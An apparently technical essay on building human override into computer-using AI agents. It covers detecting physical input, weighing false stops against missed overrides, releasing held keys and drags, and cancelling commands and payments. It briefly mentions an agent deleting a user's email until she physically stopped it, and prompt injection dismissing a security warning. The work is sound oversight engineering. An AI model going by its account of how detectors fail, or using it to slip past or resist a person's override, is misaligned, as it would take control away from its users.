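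A harness that watches only the hardware table could also miss a remote user's input, because Apple advises remote-control programs that need to track their input separately to use a private source state. Summer Yue had to run to her Mac mini to stop an agent that was deleting her email. If an agent uses the pointer, someone who connects to such a machine from a phone should be able to stop it by moving the pointer.

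The way a person shares a keyboard and mouse between computers can also change whether their input is labelled physical or emulated. A keyboard-video-mouse switch is a box that connects one keyboard, mouse and screen to several machines. Its input normally arrives through a device driver and looks physical, although a harness may have to detect a device that appears when the person switches over. Synergy, a program that shares a mouse over a network, can send input through libei, and that input arrives as emulated. The physical-only rule would then accept input from the switch but reject input from Synergy, even though the person is using the same mouse in the same way.

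Windows can report one tap on a touchscreen as both a touch and a mouse event. SDL's *Ignore synthetic mouse events generated for touchscreens*, a change to a library used by many games, explains that Windows creates these fake mouse events so that old applications still work. SDL discards them because it handles the touches directly. A harness can do the same only if it also listens for touches. Otherwise, it discards its only sign that the person has tapped the screen.

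The main drawback of the tagging rule is that it treats input from other automation as human. This is reasonable for a text expander that turns an abbreviation into a full address, because it acts for the person who typed the abbreviation. But a macro that runs every day at three o'clock is not a person taking over, and neither is a second agent on the same desktop. The harness can let the user exempt a particular tool by name, but it should not exempt all injected input, because that would bring back the physical-only rule.

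### What eight blind users wanted

There is little evidence about assistive input and computer-using agents. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, September 2026) reports a three-week study in which eight blind people aged 24 to 68 used a desktop agent called OLLA. The participants used a screen reader, software that speaks the contents of the screen. They issued 1,258 commands across 12 Windows applications, and OLLA completed 52.5% of them. It ran on GPT-5, by then an old model. Participants could open OLLA with a keyboard shortcut from anywhere on the desktop, and it gave audio feedback after each action.

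Participants wanted to stay involved when a task was ambiguous, hard to check or difficult to undo. They wanted the agent to explain its plans, ask for missing information, and let them approve, change or stop an action before it took effect. A 68-year-old participant said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Some did not want to hand over the whole task, and some avoided giving the agent work that involved banking, passwords or personal documents.

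The study did not test physical override, and eight people cannot represent all blind users, but one failure shows why blind users would need override. Asked to create a new sheet in Excel, the agent failed to register that it had done so and kept adding sheets. A sighted person might see the extra tabs appear and grab the mouse. Someone using a screen reader would have to notice the problem from the audio and would most likely respond with the keyboard, which the pointer rule ignores.

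Approval requests would not have caught that failure or saved the chat message. These users need an override that works from the keyboard and a harness that describes each action in sound soon enough for them to respond. Screen-reader users also press keys only to find out what is on the screen, so they need a way to check on the agent without stopping it.

### Checking that the detector still works

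A failed detector reports no human input, just like a working one when nobody is touching the controls, so the harness needs positive evidence that the detector is working.

The harness can use the agent's own events to check that its detector still works. A hook or tap on the shared input stream should receive the agent's input as well as the person's, so the harness can check that each event it sends comes back. Before a click, it can move the pointer to the target and wait for the detector to report the movement before pressing the button. If no report arrives, the harness has moved the pointer but not clicked anything. This lets it detect that its hook is gone even though Windows never reports the removal. The harness has to test the keyboard hook separately, because the mouse and keyboard hooks can fail independently.

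The test can miss a failure, because software events may still arrive while something is hiding hardware events. On a Mac, the harness can compare the tap with the system's count of hardware events. If that count rises by 40 mouse movements while the tap receives none, the tap is missing the person's input. On Windows, the harness can compare the hook with raw input. The system's record of whether a tap is enabled is weaker evidence, since an enabled tap may still receive no events.

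macOS handles a slow tap more openly than Windows handles a slow hook. Cheeseman, writing on an Apple mailing list, explains that the system turns off a tap that is slowing it down but sends a last event to say so, and the program can then turn the tap back on. OpenLoaf's version of an input library does this automatically so that it does not lose the next batch of keystrokes. In SDL's *if the tap is explicitly disabled by code or by another program*, the developers make an exception for a tap that someone has turned off on purpose, and leave it off.

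A harness should make the same distinction but be more cautious. After a timeout, the harness can restart the tap, but the person may have grabbed the mouse while the tap was off, so the agent should wait until the harness has tested the tap and checked the screen again. If someone disabled the tap deliberately, the agent should remain stopped until the person restarts the agent.

The detector should also be unable to block the person's input. In *macOS application hangs if accessibility changed while using CGEventTap*, a developer reports that when the user withdrew a program's accessibility permission while it was running a filtering tap, left and right clicks stopped working until the Mac restarted. A tap that only listened did not have this problem. Listening is enough to detect an override, since the input gate blocks the agent's actions and doesn't need to block the person's input.

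When the detector fails, the agent should stop, even if nobody has asked it to. Stopping usually does little harm, but continuing leaves the person trusting a control that doesn't work, and they may discover this only when the agent is deleting their mail. The gate should therefore stay closed by default and open for each action only if the detector has recently passed a test. If the detector crashes, it stops passing tests, so the gate stays closed without special code to recognise the crash. The harness should then display the reason for the pause as text that a screen reader can speak, because an unexplained pause looks the same as an agent waiting for a page to load.

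## Deciding which input should stop the agent

A working detector can establish that a person moved the mouse, but that person may not want to take over. Someone watching an agent fill in a form may push the pointer off a line they want to read, or knock the desk with their knee. If the agent stops every time this happens, they will probably turn the detector off.

Autopilot designers face the same problem. *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), a guidance document from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, defines an override as an action by the crew to prevent, oppose or alter what the autopilot is doing without first switching it off. This definition depends on the crew's intent, which no sensor can measure. A harness likewise has to estimate the probability that the person wants control and weigh the consequences of being wrong.

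### What each error costs

Let p be the probability that an input is an intended override. If the agent stops, there is a 1 − p chance of a false yield, which costs C_false. If it continues, there is a p chance of a missed override, which costs C_missed. Stopping has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) C_false is less than p C_missed, which rearranges to:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

Suppose a false yield wastes 20 seconds, because the person has to notice that the agent has stopped and start it again. A missed override wastes 10 minutes, because the person has to find and undo what the agent did. The agent should then stop whenever the chance that the person wants it to is above 20 / (20 + 600), or about 3%.

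Horvitz derived a rule of the same form for LookOut, his email assistant. He gave a utility u to each of four outcomes, in which the system acts (A) or does not (¬A) and the user has the goal in question (G) or does not (¬G). Acting and not acting are equally good at this probability:

p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

Here A means stopping the agent and G means that the person wants control. A false yield loses u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G) in utility, and a missed override loses u(A,G) − u(¬A,G). LookOut could always do nothing and cause little harm. The threshold is so low in this example because a computer-using agent is already acting when the input arrives, and it carries on if the harness does nothing.

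Horvitz also showed that the threshold should change with the situation. For example, it falls when the user is in a hurry and would lose more if the system failed to help. For an agent, the most useful context is the action it is about to take. If the agent is only about to scroll down a page, a missed override might waste 5 seconds, and the threshold rises to 80%. If it is about to make a payment that would take five hours of phone calls to reverse, the threshold falls to about 0.1%.

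The harness can check which action comes next, so it can make this adjustment without any information about the person. The adjustment is harder when the model has returned a long program, because the harness may not be able to identify the line that sends the payment. Seconds are also a poor measure of some harms, because no amount of work will recall an email that the wrong person has already read.

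### Why most of the stops will be false

Real overrides are rare compared with incidental inputs, so even a good detector stops the agent mostly by mistake. Suppose that in an hour of shared use a person makes one real override and 200 incidental inputs, counting a whole movement or burst of typing as one input. If the detector recognises 99% of real overrides and wrongly flags 2% of incidental inputs, it will stop the agent about five times in that hour, about once for the real override and four times (200 × 0.02) by mistake.

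This is still worthwhile given the time losses used above. Four false yields waste 80 seconds, and the 1% chance of missing the real override adds an expected 6 seconds, for a total of 86. An agent that stopped at every input would waste 4,000 seconds, which is more than the full hour, and one that never stopped would waste 600.

The threshold rule gives the same answer. Before the harness examines an input, the chance that it is an override is 1 in 201, or about 0.5%, which is below the 3% threshold. Once the detector has flagged the input, the chance is about 20%, well above the threshold.

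Reducing false yields usually means missing more overrides. The table compares this detector with a stricter one that recognises 95% of overrides and flags 0.5% of incidental inputs.

| Detector | False yields per hour | Expected cost per hour if a miss costs 10 minutes | Expected cost per hour if a miss costs an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 2% false alarms | 4 | 86 seconds | 116 seconds |
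| 95% detection, 0.5% false alarms | 1 | 50 seconds | 200 seconds |

The stricter detector is better for routine work but worse when a mistake could do serious harm. These figures are all invented, and a developer would have to log real sessions to get real ones.

The arithmetic also leaves out how errors affect one another. The fifth false yield in an hour is more annoying than the first, and a person who turns the detector off loses all of its protection. Most missed overrides, however, would only be late stops, because someone who grabs the mouse and gets no response will keep moving it, giving the detector another chance a moment later. The harm from a late stop depends on what the agent does in the extra second.

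### Size, duration and context

The simplest way to filter out accidental touches is to ignore small ones. Under FAA guidance, an autopilot should disengage when a pilot applies a "significant" force to the controls, meaning enough to suggest the pilot means to overpower it. It should stay engaged if the pilot gently bumps the control column while getting into or out of the seat. The FAA gives 25 pounds as a threshold that has worked on some aircraft outside the approach to landing.

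The FAA has accepted higher forces on some aircraft during approaches, landings and aborted landings, to reduce unwanted disengagements. This fits the threshold rule, since losing the autopilot by accident is more dangerous close to the ground. On a desktop, the threshold would usually be lowered at critical moments instead. Just before an agent submits a payment, a false yield does no more harm than usual but a missed override does far more, so the harness should make the agent easier to stop.

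The duration of an input also helps show whether it is deliberate. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in their lane, the driver can override the automatic steering by turning the wheel, but only past a threshold that must specify both a force and a duration. Someone who wants to steer keeps pushing the wheel, whereas a knee that hits it may push hard but only for an instant.

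A harness could combine distance and time in a similar way, for example by requiring the pointer to travel at least 30 pixels and keep moving for a fifth of a second. The right numbers would depend on the mouse, the screen and the person's hands. Someone with a tremor may cross the threshold constantly, and someone with limited movement may never reach it, so the user needs to be able to change it.

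Mouse movement is weaker evidence of intent than force on a control column. Hardly anyone pushes a column with 25 pounds of force by accident, but a mouse may move as far when a sleeve catches it as when someone grabs it in alarm. Clicks and typing are better evidence of deliberate use, although the person may be working in another window rather than trying to stop the agent.

Gentle input can also matter if it continues. The FAA warns about a pilot who pushes steadily but with too little force to disengage the autopilot. If the automatic trim, which adjusts the aircraft's balance, keeps countering the pilot's input, the aircraft may lurch when the autopilot disengages. On a desktop, a person might move the pointer 10 pixels at a time while the harness keeps moving it back to click. Each movement is too small to stop the agent, so the pointer seems to resist the person. The harness should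 add up movement over several seconds and treat repeated small corrections as an attempt to take over.

An agent can use context to tell apart inputs that look identical. Regulation 157 requires the steering threshold to depend partly on whether the driver is attentive, which the car judges from signs such as gaze direction and head movement. Attentiveness matters because these drivers may be doing something else. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, cars approved under the regulation for use in the United Kingdom should count as self-driving, meaning that nobody needs to monitor them.

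The harness can judge whether a person means to stop the agent without tracking their eyes through the webcam, which few people would want. A pointer moving towards the agent's window is more likely to signal an override than one moving between two of the person's own documents. Clicking "Cancel" in the form that the agent is filling in is about as clear a signal as pressing a stop button. An input that arrives a second after the agent has opened an unexpected window should count for more than the same input during a long, uneventful wait.

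The woman who was writing a chat message while the agent filled in a purchase form shows a limit of this approach. She did not want to stop the agent when she typed "Meet me at the", and an accurate detector would have classified her input that way. The agent's next click still took the keyboard focus away from her. The harness therefore has to check whether the agent's next action would interfere with what the person is doing, as well as whether the person wants control. It should have delayed the click until she finished typing, without abandoning the purchase form.

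### Pause first, then decide

The threshold rule covers only stopping the agent or letting it continue, but the harness can also briefly close the input gate, keep the task intact, and wait for better evidence. LookOut's middle option was to ask the user. Horvitz justified it on the grounds that a needless question did less harm than opening a calendar the user didn't want, though asking was less helpful than acting when the user did want help.

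The same calculation works for pausing. Suppose that an unnecessary pause loses 2 seconds. If the person did want control, the pause loses 5 seconds, because they have to confirm the takeover. Full cancellation loses no time if the person wanted it and 20 seconds if not, and continuing through a real override still loses 10 minutes. At these values, continuing is best when the probability of an override is below about 0.3%, cancelling is best above about 78%, and pausing is best in between.

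An unexamined touch, at 0.5%, falls into the middle range, so the harness should pause at the first sign of human input. Pausing for all 200 incidental inputs would take at most 400 seconds an hour. The actual delay would be smaller, because a pause adds no delay if it ends while the harness is still waiting for the model's next output.

The response could work like this:

1. When human input arrives, close the gate at once and keep any remaining actions in the queue.
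2. For about a second, collect evidence, such as how far the pointer travels, which window it enters, and whether the person clicks or types.
3. If the input was tiny, nothing followed and the screen has not changed, reopen the gate.
4. If the person is working in another window, hold any action that would interfere, and keep the task.
5. If the person clicks or types in the agent's window, or uses a stop control, cancel the queued actions and leave the person in control.
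6. If the evidence is unclear, stay paused and ask.

The question in the last step should not take the keyboard focus, because a person who is typing when it appears might accidentally answer it with the next press of the space bar. Cancelling the queue also does not determine what happens to an action that has already begun.

The order of the steps matters because the fast decision needs less information than the slow one. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) describes a similar order for a robot's response to physical contact. The robot first detects the contact, then works out where it happened and how strong it was. Next it classifies the contact, for example as accidental or intentional, and reacts. It decides whether to resume the task only after it has reached a safe state. Only the steps from classification onwards depend on context.

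Haddadin and colleagues recommend building the reaction into the lowest level of the robot's control system, because contact develops too quickly for slow reasoning. Similarly, an agent's harness should close the gate without waiting for the model. A model could later help interpret what the person did. Haddadin and colleagues describe deciding what to do after a contact as a relatively open problem that a controller can't solve alone.

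Detecting contact is harder for a robot than detecting user input is for a harness. Some robots look for sudden changes in motor current, or compare the torque they need with the torque a model predicts. These values vary a great deal in normal movement, so it is difficult to choose a threshold that is sensitive without causing false alarms. A harness can compare the events that arrive with an exact record of the events it sent.

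Stopping safely is easier for a desktop agent than for a robot arm. An arm that freezes may pin the person it has touched, so moving back or going limp can be safer. A paused agent rarely traps anyone, although it might leave a mouse button held down. However, pausing immediately is more important on a desktop. Haddadin and colleagues note that people generally move about ten times faster than typical robots with high gear ratios, but an agent can click several times before a person's hand reaches the mouse.

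### A stop key or any touch

Claude Code avoids most of this guesswork by having a stop key, Esc. It shows a notice about the key the first time Claude uses the computer in each turn. Pressing Ctrl+C in the terminal window also stops Claude. Either method brings back the applications Claude Code hid while it worked. Anthropic does not list moving the mouse as a way to stop Claude.

Many programs already use Esc to close a dialog, so pressing it to stop the agent could also dismiss whatever dialog was open. Claude Code prevents this by consuming the key press, so the application never receives it. Anthropic's reason is that prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document influence the model, might otherwise use Esc to dismiss a security warning. Consuming the key also keeps a half-completed invoice on the screen if someone presses Esc in alarm while the agent has it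 open.

Pressing Esc is much clearer evidence than moving the mouse that a person wants the agent to stop, so a stop key should cause few false yields. The person might still press Esc out of habit to close a menu of their own, though this is less likely while their other applications are hidden. A missed override is the greater danger, because someone who overlooks the notice may grab the mouse instead of pressing Esc.

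US regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, require a quick disengagement control for the autopilot on each pilot's control wheel, and they require that the autopilot create no hazard if the crew simply pushes against it using the flight controls. The FAA says a pilot might push against the autopilot when a collision warning calls for an immediate and forceful manoeuvre. A computer user who sees an agent about to send the wrong file has a similar reason to reach for the mouse instead of looking for a stop key.

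Cars have stricter rules about accidental use of the off switch. UNECE Regulation 157 requires protection such as a long press, a double press or two inputs at once, and the car must also check that the driver is in control of the steering. This is because a car at motorway speed always needs someone to steer it. A desktop can safely have nobody in control for a while, so requiring a double press would add little safety and would delay an urgent stop.

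Regulation 157 also allows a car to reduce or suppress a driver's input when it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. Developers should not copy this for desktop agents. A car can measure the distance to the vehicle beside it, but an agent has no comparable way to tell whether its user is making a mistake.

In the mode that lets Codex work on a locked Mac, any local input it detects relocks the Mac until someone unlocks it by hand. OpenAI specifies no minimum movement, so input far slighter than a deliberate key press is enough.

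Codex can be this sensitive because nobody is supposed to be at the keyboard. In the shared-desktop example above, one input in 201 was a real override, but at a locked Mac, most inputs probably mean that someone is there. That person may be the owner, who has returned and wants the computer, or a stranger, who should not be using a machine signed in to the owner's accounts. Relocking is the right response to both, so Codex does not need to determine what the person wants.

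False yields waste more time in this mode, however. If a cat walks over the keyboard while the owner is away, the task may wait hours for the owner to return. Suppose that the wait is three hours and that leaving the Mac open to a stranger would be as bad as losing nine. The threshold is then 3 / (3 + 9), or 25%, much higher than on the shared desktop. Relocking still makes sense if, say, nine inputs in ten come from a person. The same trigger would make Codex useless in its ordinary background mode, where the person is expected to keep using the keyboard and mouse.

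### Announcing the change of control

Whichever trigger a developer chooses, people will sometimes stop the agent by accident, and they may not notice. The crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 shows how dangerous an unnoticed change of control can be.

On the night of December 29, 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 was approaching Miami when the light that confirms the nose wheel is locked down did not come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, switched on the autopilot and tried to find out what was wrong. *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the next few minutes.

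A push on the control column could switch off the autopilot's altitude hold. The force needed was 15 pounds for one of the aircraft's two autopilot computers and 20 for the other. The push would not move the autopilot's main lever, and it might not set off a disconnection warning. The pilots would see only that a light had gone out and that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from their panels.

The flight recorder registered a slight downward movement 288 seconds before the crash, just as the captain was telling another crew member to go below and check the wheel. The NTSB thought the captain could conceivably have pushed the column as he turned to speak. Because the two computers had different force thresholds, the captain's panel could have shown altitude hold as off while the first officer's showed it as on. But investigators believed the crew was using the 20-pound computer, in which case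 both displays would have been correct, and they concluded that the mismatch was not critical.

The autopilot kept controlling the aircraft's heading while the aircraft lost height. When the plane was 250 feet too low, a half-second chime sounded, and nobody in the cockpit mentioned it. According to the FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a flashing light would normally have accompanied the chime, but Eastern's aircraft disabled that light below 2,500 feet. About a minute and a half after the chime, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The aircraft hit the Everglades seven seconds later. Ninety-nine people died in the crash, and two survivors later died of their injuries.

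The accidental push remains a hypothesis. According to the FAA's account, investigators never determined why the descent began. The NTSB blamed the crew's failure to watch the instruments while preoccupied with the light. But people often turn their attention elsewhere after delegating a task, so designers should expect this. US regulations now require a distinct visible and audible warning when an autopilot disengages. Pilots must also be able to see which mode is active and when it changes, and under the rules in the eCFR, the position of a switch is not enough to show this.

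A stopped agent is much less dangerous than a descending aircraft. The harm comes when the user believes the agent is still working. Suppose a woman leaves an agent to submit a grant application by one o'clock and knocks the mouse as she gets up for lunch. If the harness stops the agent and shows only a small grey icon, she will find out when she returns at two, after the deadline. A sound as she stands up would let her restart the agent, and a message to her phone would reach her if she had already left the room.

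The person may also make the opposite mistake and believe that all work has ended when the agent has only partly stopped. Flight 401's autopilot had stopped holding the altitude but was still steering. Similarly, an override might block an agent's clicks but leave a script running and changing files. The notice should name anything still running and stay on the screen until the person dismisses it or gives control back to the agent.

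## Stopping in the middle of an action

Once a person has clearly taken control, the agent has to yield, but it may have an in-flight action, meaning one that has begun but not finished. It may have pressed a mouse button without releasing it, typed half a word, or started a program that is still changing files. If the harness just froze, the person would be left with a computer that has a button held down and a program still running.

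### The interrupt sequence

A harness can stop the agent in eight steps:

1. Close the input gate, so that no new click or keystroke from the agent gets through.
2. Discard the events waiting in the harness's own queue.
3. Release the keys and mouse buttons that the agent is holding down.
4. Stop any program or command that the agent is running.
5. Cancel the model's generation of its next output.
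6. Mark the requests that never ran as cancelled.
7. Record what the agent did and where it stopped.
8. Show the person that they have control.

Closing the gate, clearing the queue and releasing the held keys should take a few milliseconds at most, because the person's hand is already on the mouse and they may click at any moment. Stopping a program or the model can take seconds, so the harness should do that in the background. It can show "Stopping" as soon as the gate closes, but it should not show "You have control" until the agent's keys are released, because the person's clicks may not work normally before then.

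A closed gate still has to let some input events through. Releasing a key is an input event, so a gate that blocked everything would leave Shift held down if the agent was pressing it when stopped. The exception should cover only cleanup events that the harness creates, not events the model requested.

Tools for controlling browsers already have a command, described in MDN's *input.releaseActions command*, that releases all held keys and pointer buttons and resets the input state. To do this, the software has to record what it pressed. Chen (2019), *[ChromeDriver] Implement Release Actions for keys*, a change to the program that automates Chrome, uses a list of pending releases to release keys in the reverse of the order in which they were pressed. A desktop harness needs a similar list, but it should release only the agent's keys, since the person may be holding Shift themselves.

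The model will eventually need an accurate account of the cancelled actions. Anthropic's API rejects the next request to the model if any action in the previous batch lacks a result. When an action fails, the harness has to describe the failure and answer every later action in the batch with a fixed text: "Not executed: an earlier computer action in this turn failed." After an override, that text alone could lead the model to retry a click as if it had missed. To prevent this, the harness can give the real reason in the interrupted action's result, for example "The user took control after 12 of 18 characters". It should hold all these results back until the person returns control, because sending them prompts the model for its next action.

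### Why the gate belongs next to input delivery

If the harness checks for an override only before it carries out each request, the agent may be slow to stop, because a single request can take a long time. The sample code in Glama's *Automating macOS using Claude* (2024), written for an early version of Claude's computer tool, types text in groups of 50 characters with a delay of 12 milliseconds per character. A 2,000-character email would take about 24 seconds, and the agent could keep typing for almost all of that time after the person had grabbed the mouse. Checking between groups would cut the longest wait to 0.6 seconds, and checking before each character would cut it to 12 milliseconds.

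Drags have the same problem. Another code sample published by Glama sends a drag as one command that presses the button, moves the pointer and releases the button. A check in the agent loop can prevent the drag if it runs before the command, but it can't interrupt the drag once it has started.

The loop is an even worse place for the gate when the model writes programs, because a single call can update 29 sales leads. A gate in the driver that delivers input to the operating system can stop such a program's next click even if the program never checks for an override.

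Even there, the detector might close the gate a millisecond after the harness has checked it, and the harness would still send the click it had approved. To prevent this, the harness should check the gate and send the event in a single step that the detector cannot interrupt. At most one event can then follow the override. Each action should also carry a number that identifies the current period of agent control, and the harness should increase this number at every override. If a delayed click arrives after the gate has reopened, the harness can then drop it because its number is out of date.

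A gate on the mouse and keyboard covers only part of what an agent can do. A program the agent started can delete a file or send a web request without using the input driver, so file and network access need their own gates, and the harness also has to stop the program.

### Clicks the model has not finished choosing

While the harness blocks further actions, the model may still be choosing its next click from a screenshot that the person's actions have made outdated. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 6.51 seconds between observing the screen and acting on it in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. The paper describes NightWatch, a system that cancels the model's work when the screen changes.

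NightWatch adds a small vision model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to the harness. This watcher follows the screen at 10 frames a second and answers questions from a fixed list of 16, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the agent's target is still visible. It gives each answer as a probability. Ordinary code compares the probabilities with fixed thresholds and can intervene in three ways:

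- It interrupts the main model's reasoning if a new dialog, an error or a different page appears.
- It voids a finished action, just before the harness would carry it out, if the target has disappeared or something covers it.
- It wakes the agent after an action as soon as the screen has settled, which replaces the usual fixed wait.

In one test, a colour-matching game, the main model took 5.8 seconds to produce a click on a cyan square. The squares changed places in the meantime, so the click would have landed on an orange one. NightWatch discarded it, and the model's next click solved the task.

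Su and colleagues ran NightWatch on 100 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified, three times each. With the larger of two main models, it reduced the share of steps with a stale action (one that the changing screen had made invalid) from 17.4% to 8.3%. Time spent outside the main model's calls fell from 197.4 to 132.7 seconds per task. The success rate was 68.0% with NightWatch and 66.3% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

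Waking the agent sooner accounted for most of the time saved. NightWatch interrupted the model's reasoning only about once every two tasks and voided an action about once every 33 tasks. It intervened more often on 49 web tasks in which the page kept changing. On these tasks, the larger model's success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, but this gain is uncertain because the standard deviations over three runs were 4 to 5 points. The smaller model's success rate did not change.

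The best evidence for voiding comes from an experiment on the same web tasks. With voiding switched off, the share of actions whose target had changed before the click rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. Voiding also wasted little work on the desktop tasks, where the larger model lost an average of 2.5 seconds of generation per task.

NightWatch's watcher receives only images of the screen, not mouse or keyboard events, so it does not detect human overrides. In the earlier example, where the woman typed "station" into the agent's purchase form, NightWatch would probably have let the agent type its text after hers, because the field was still there and no dialog or error had appeared. NightWatch may also intervene when nobody is present, for instance when a page loads an advertisement over a button.

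NightWatch's response to an interruption would also be wrong for an override. It takes a new screenshot and restarts the model's reasoning at once, so the agent would try to take the pointer back a few seconds after the person had taken it. A developer could still reuse its code for cancelling reasoning and discarding clicks, with the human-input detector as the trigger and no restart until the person gives control back.

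### Pressed buttons, held keys and half-typed text

Anthropic provides separate requests for pressing and releasing the left mouse button, so that Claude can perform drags too complicated for the ordinary drag request. Claude may take several seconds between the two. If a person overrides Claude in that time, the button stays down, and the person's first mouse movement drags or selects whatever is under the pointer.

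Most on-screen buttons act when the user releases the mouse button, so if an override interrupts the agent after it has pressed on "Submit", releasing in the same place submits the form. People avoid this by sliding the pointer off the on-screen button before they let go, and a harness can do the same. For an ordinary click, the harness can send the press and the release together, so that an override can't interrupt the click partway through.

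A held Shift key is more dangerous because the person can't see it. An agent might select the first message in an inbox and hold Shift to select several more. The person takes the mouse and clicks the fortieth message to read it, but because Shift is still down, the mail program selects all 40. If the person then presses Delete to remove that one message, the program deletes all 40.

Claude can ask to hold a key for up to 300 seconds. A simple harness would press the key, wait, and then release it. If the override kills that code during the wait, the key stays pressed. The harness therefore has to store the list of held keys somewhere that survives the stop, such as in a small separate process.

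Half-typed text can look finished. If the agent is entering a quantity of 100 and stops after two keystrokes, the form contains 10, which is also a valid quantity. Someone who has taken over to correct the delivery address may not notice. It is safer for the harness to leave the text alone, record how many characters were entered, and name the unfinished field in the notice that tells the person they have control. If the harness tried to delete the text, its backspaces would go to whichever window now has focus and could erase part of a chat message the person is typing.

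If the harness sends text in a single SendInput call, the person's letters can't get mixed into it, but the harness can't stop partway through. If it makes one call per character, it can stop immediately, but the person's letters can get mixed in. Sending a word at a time is a reasonable compromise for prose. A number or a date should go in one call, because a partly typed one may mean something else.

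### A drag, from press to release

A drag is the hardest of these cases. Suppose an agent is filing an invoice by dragging it from (200, 300) to a folder called "Paid" at (600, 300). The agent presses the mouse button and moves the pointer 10 pixels every 20 milliseconds, so the drag takes 0.8 seconds. Halfway there, as the pointer passes over a folder called "Rejected" at (400, 300), the person takes hold of the mouse and the gate closes.

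Suppose an agent is dragging an invoice to the "Paid" folder, and a person grabs the mouse while the pointer is over "Rejected". If the harness releases the button immediately, the invoice drops into "Rejected" without an error message, and a poorly designed log would record only that the drag had stopped. If the harness keeps the button down, the invoice follows the pointer as the person moves it, until something releases the button. Finishing the drag would take another 0.4 seconds and put the invoice in "Paid", as the agent intended. But the person may have grabbed the mouse because "Paid" was the wrong folder, and they are now moving the same pointer the agent needs to finish the drag.

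The harness should therefore cancel the drag. In many programs, pressing Esc during a drag returns the file to where it came from. Some programs ignore Esc, so the harness shouldn't release the button over "Rejected" after sending it. Instead, it should move the pointer back to (200, 300), release the button there, and return the pointer to where the person had it. Dropping a file where it started normally changes nothing, so this works even if the program ignored Esc. The person might see the pointer flicker. On a Mac, the harness should use ordinary movement events for this, because warping the pointer can briefly block the person's mouse.

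For this procedure, the harness has to record where the drag began. It should send Esc only if its list shows that the agent is holding the button, because otherwise the key might close a dialog. If Esc is also the person's stop key and the harness consumes it, as Claude Code does, the controlled program never receives the person's key press, so the harness has to send its own.

An agent on Windows may hold Ctrl during a drag to copy a file instead of moving it. Because Ctrl+Esc opens the Start menu, the harness should release Ctrl before it sends Esc, even though ChromeDriver's reverse order would release Ctrl last.

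Moving the pointer back to the start works when the agent is dragging a file, but in a drawing program it would add a second line across the picture. If the agent was only selecting text, the harness can release the button anywhere. When the harness can't identify what the agent was dragging, it should still release the button, then take a screenshot and tell the person that the result needs checking.

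### Commands and payments

Like a drag, a command can be left half-finished, but it can involve many more objects. If an agent runs a command that moves 500 invoices to another folder, an override might stop it after 212. The invoices are then split between the two folders, and someone who opens either one may not notice that some are missing.

On Linux and macOS, the harness can send a program a termination signal, which gives the program a chance to finish its current file and clean up, or a kill signal, which ends it without warning. It makes sense to send the termination signal first, wait perhaps two seconds, and then kill any processes still running. The signals have to reach every process the command started, because a script may have launched other programs. A command running on another machine may continue after the local program that started it ends, so the harness should list it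 as possibly still running.

Sometimes stopping does more harm than finishing, for example when a program is halfway through converting a database to a new format. A developer can mark such commands in advance so that the harness lets them finish and tells the person they are still running. The harness should stop all other commands by default, since the command may be the reason for the override, as it was for Summer Yue.

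No step in the sequence can recall a payment that the browser has already sent, and this problem grows as agents finish more actions before anyone can react. If the harness closes the page to stop the agent, the bank may take the money but the confirmation may never arrive, leaving it unclear to both the person and the agent whether the payment went through. The harness should instead leave the page open, record the outcome as unknown, and block any second attempt until someone has checked the first.

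### Cancellation in POSIX, Java and Haskell

Programmers faced the same problem decades ago when they tried to make one thread of a program stop another. POSIX, a standard for Unix-like operating systems, offers two kinds of cancellation. Under deferred cancellation, the default, a thread keeps running until it next calls a function designated as a cancellation point. Under asynchronous cancellation, it can stop at any instant.

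The manual page *pthread_setcancelstate(3)*, from the Linux man-pages project, calls immediate stopping "rarely useful". A thread that can stop anywhere cannot safely reserve memory or take a lock, which is a marker that keeps other threads away from shared data. Nobody could tell afterwards whether the thread stopped before taking the lock, while holding it, or after releasing it. Stopping a harness at an arbitrary instant creates the same uncertainty about whether the mouse button is down.

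The manual also describes a third setting, which lets a thread disable cancellation during a brief critical action. Any cancellation request is held until the action is over. Programmers should not use this setting for long periods or around operations that may wait a long time, because the thread would stop responding to cancellation requests.

Java's Thread.stop method, since abandoned, stopped a thread immediately, wherever it was in its work, and released all its locks. OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024) explains that other threads could then use data that the stopped thread had only half changed. For example, if a thread moving $100 between two accounts stops after subtracting the money from one, another thread can read the balances and get a total that is $100 short. The program gives no warning, and the errors might appear hours or even days later.

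Cleaning up afterwards was impractical because the stop could arrive at almost any line, so programmers would have had to study all their locked code for its effects. A second stop could also arrive during the cleanup from the first. The same can happen with an agent if a person gets no immediate response and grabs the mouse again. The harness's cleanup should therefore be safe to repeat. For example, the harness can release each key and immediately remove it from the list.

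Java's developers recommend a variable that the thread checks regularly, together with an interrupt that wakes the thread if it is waiting. The thread then stops at a point its programmer chose. This works only if the thread is written to respond, and OpenJDK says there is no general way to stop one that doesn't respond to the interrupt. Bateman's *Remove Thread.stop* reports that Java's developers discouraged the older method, `Thread.stop`, for more than 25 years, made it fail with an error from version 20, and approved its removal in version 26.

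An agent's harness can avoid the weakness in Java's replacement, because the input gate checks for a stop before every event and the model's program doesn't have to. After a stop, the program may keep running until the harness kills it, but the gate blocks its clicks.

The programming language Haskell lets programmers mark a section of code as blocked, so that an interruption waits until the section ends, and unblock long computations inside it so that those can still be interrupted. Marlow, Peyton Jones and colleagues described this design in *Asynchronous Exceptions in Haskell* (2001). They wanted one thread to be able to interrupt another at any point, for example when a user clicks the stop button in a web browser, but considered a simple kill command unacceptable for much the same reasons as Java's developers.

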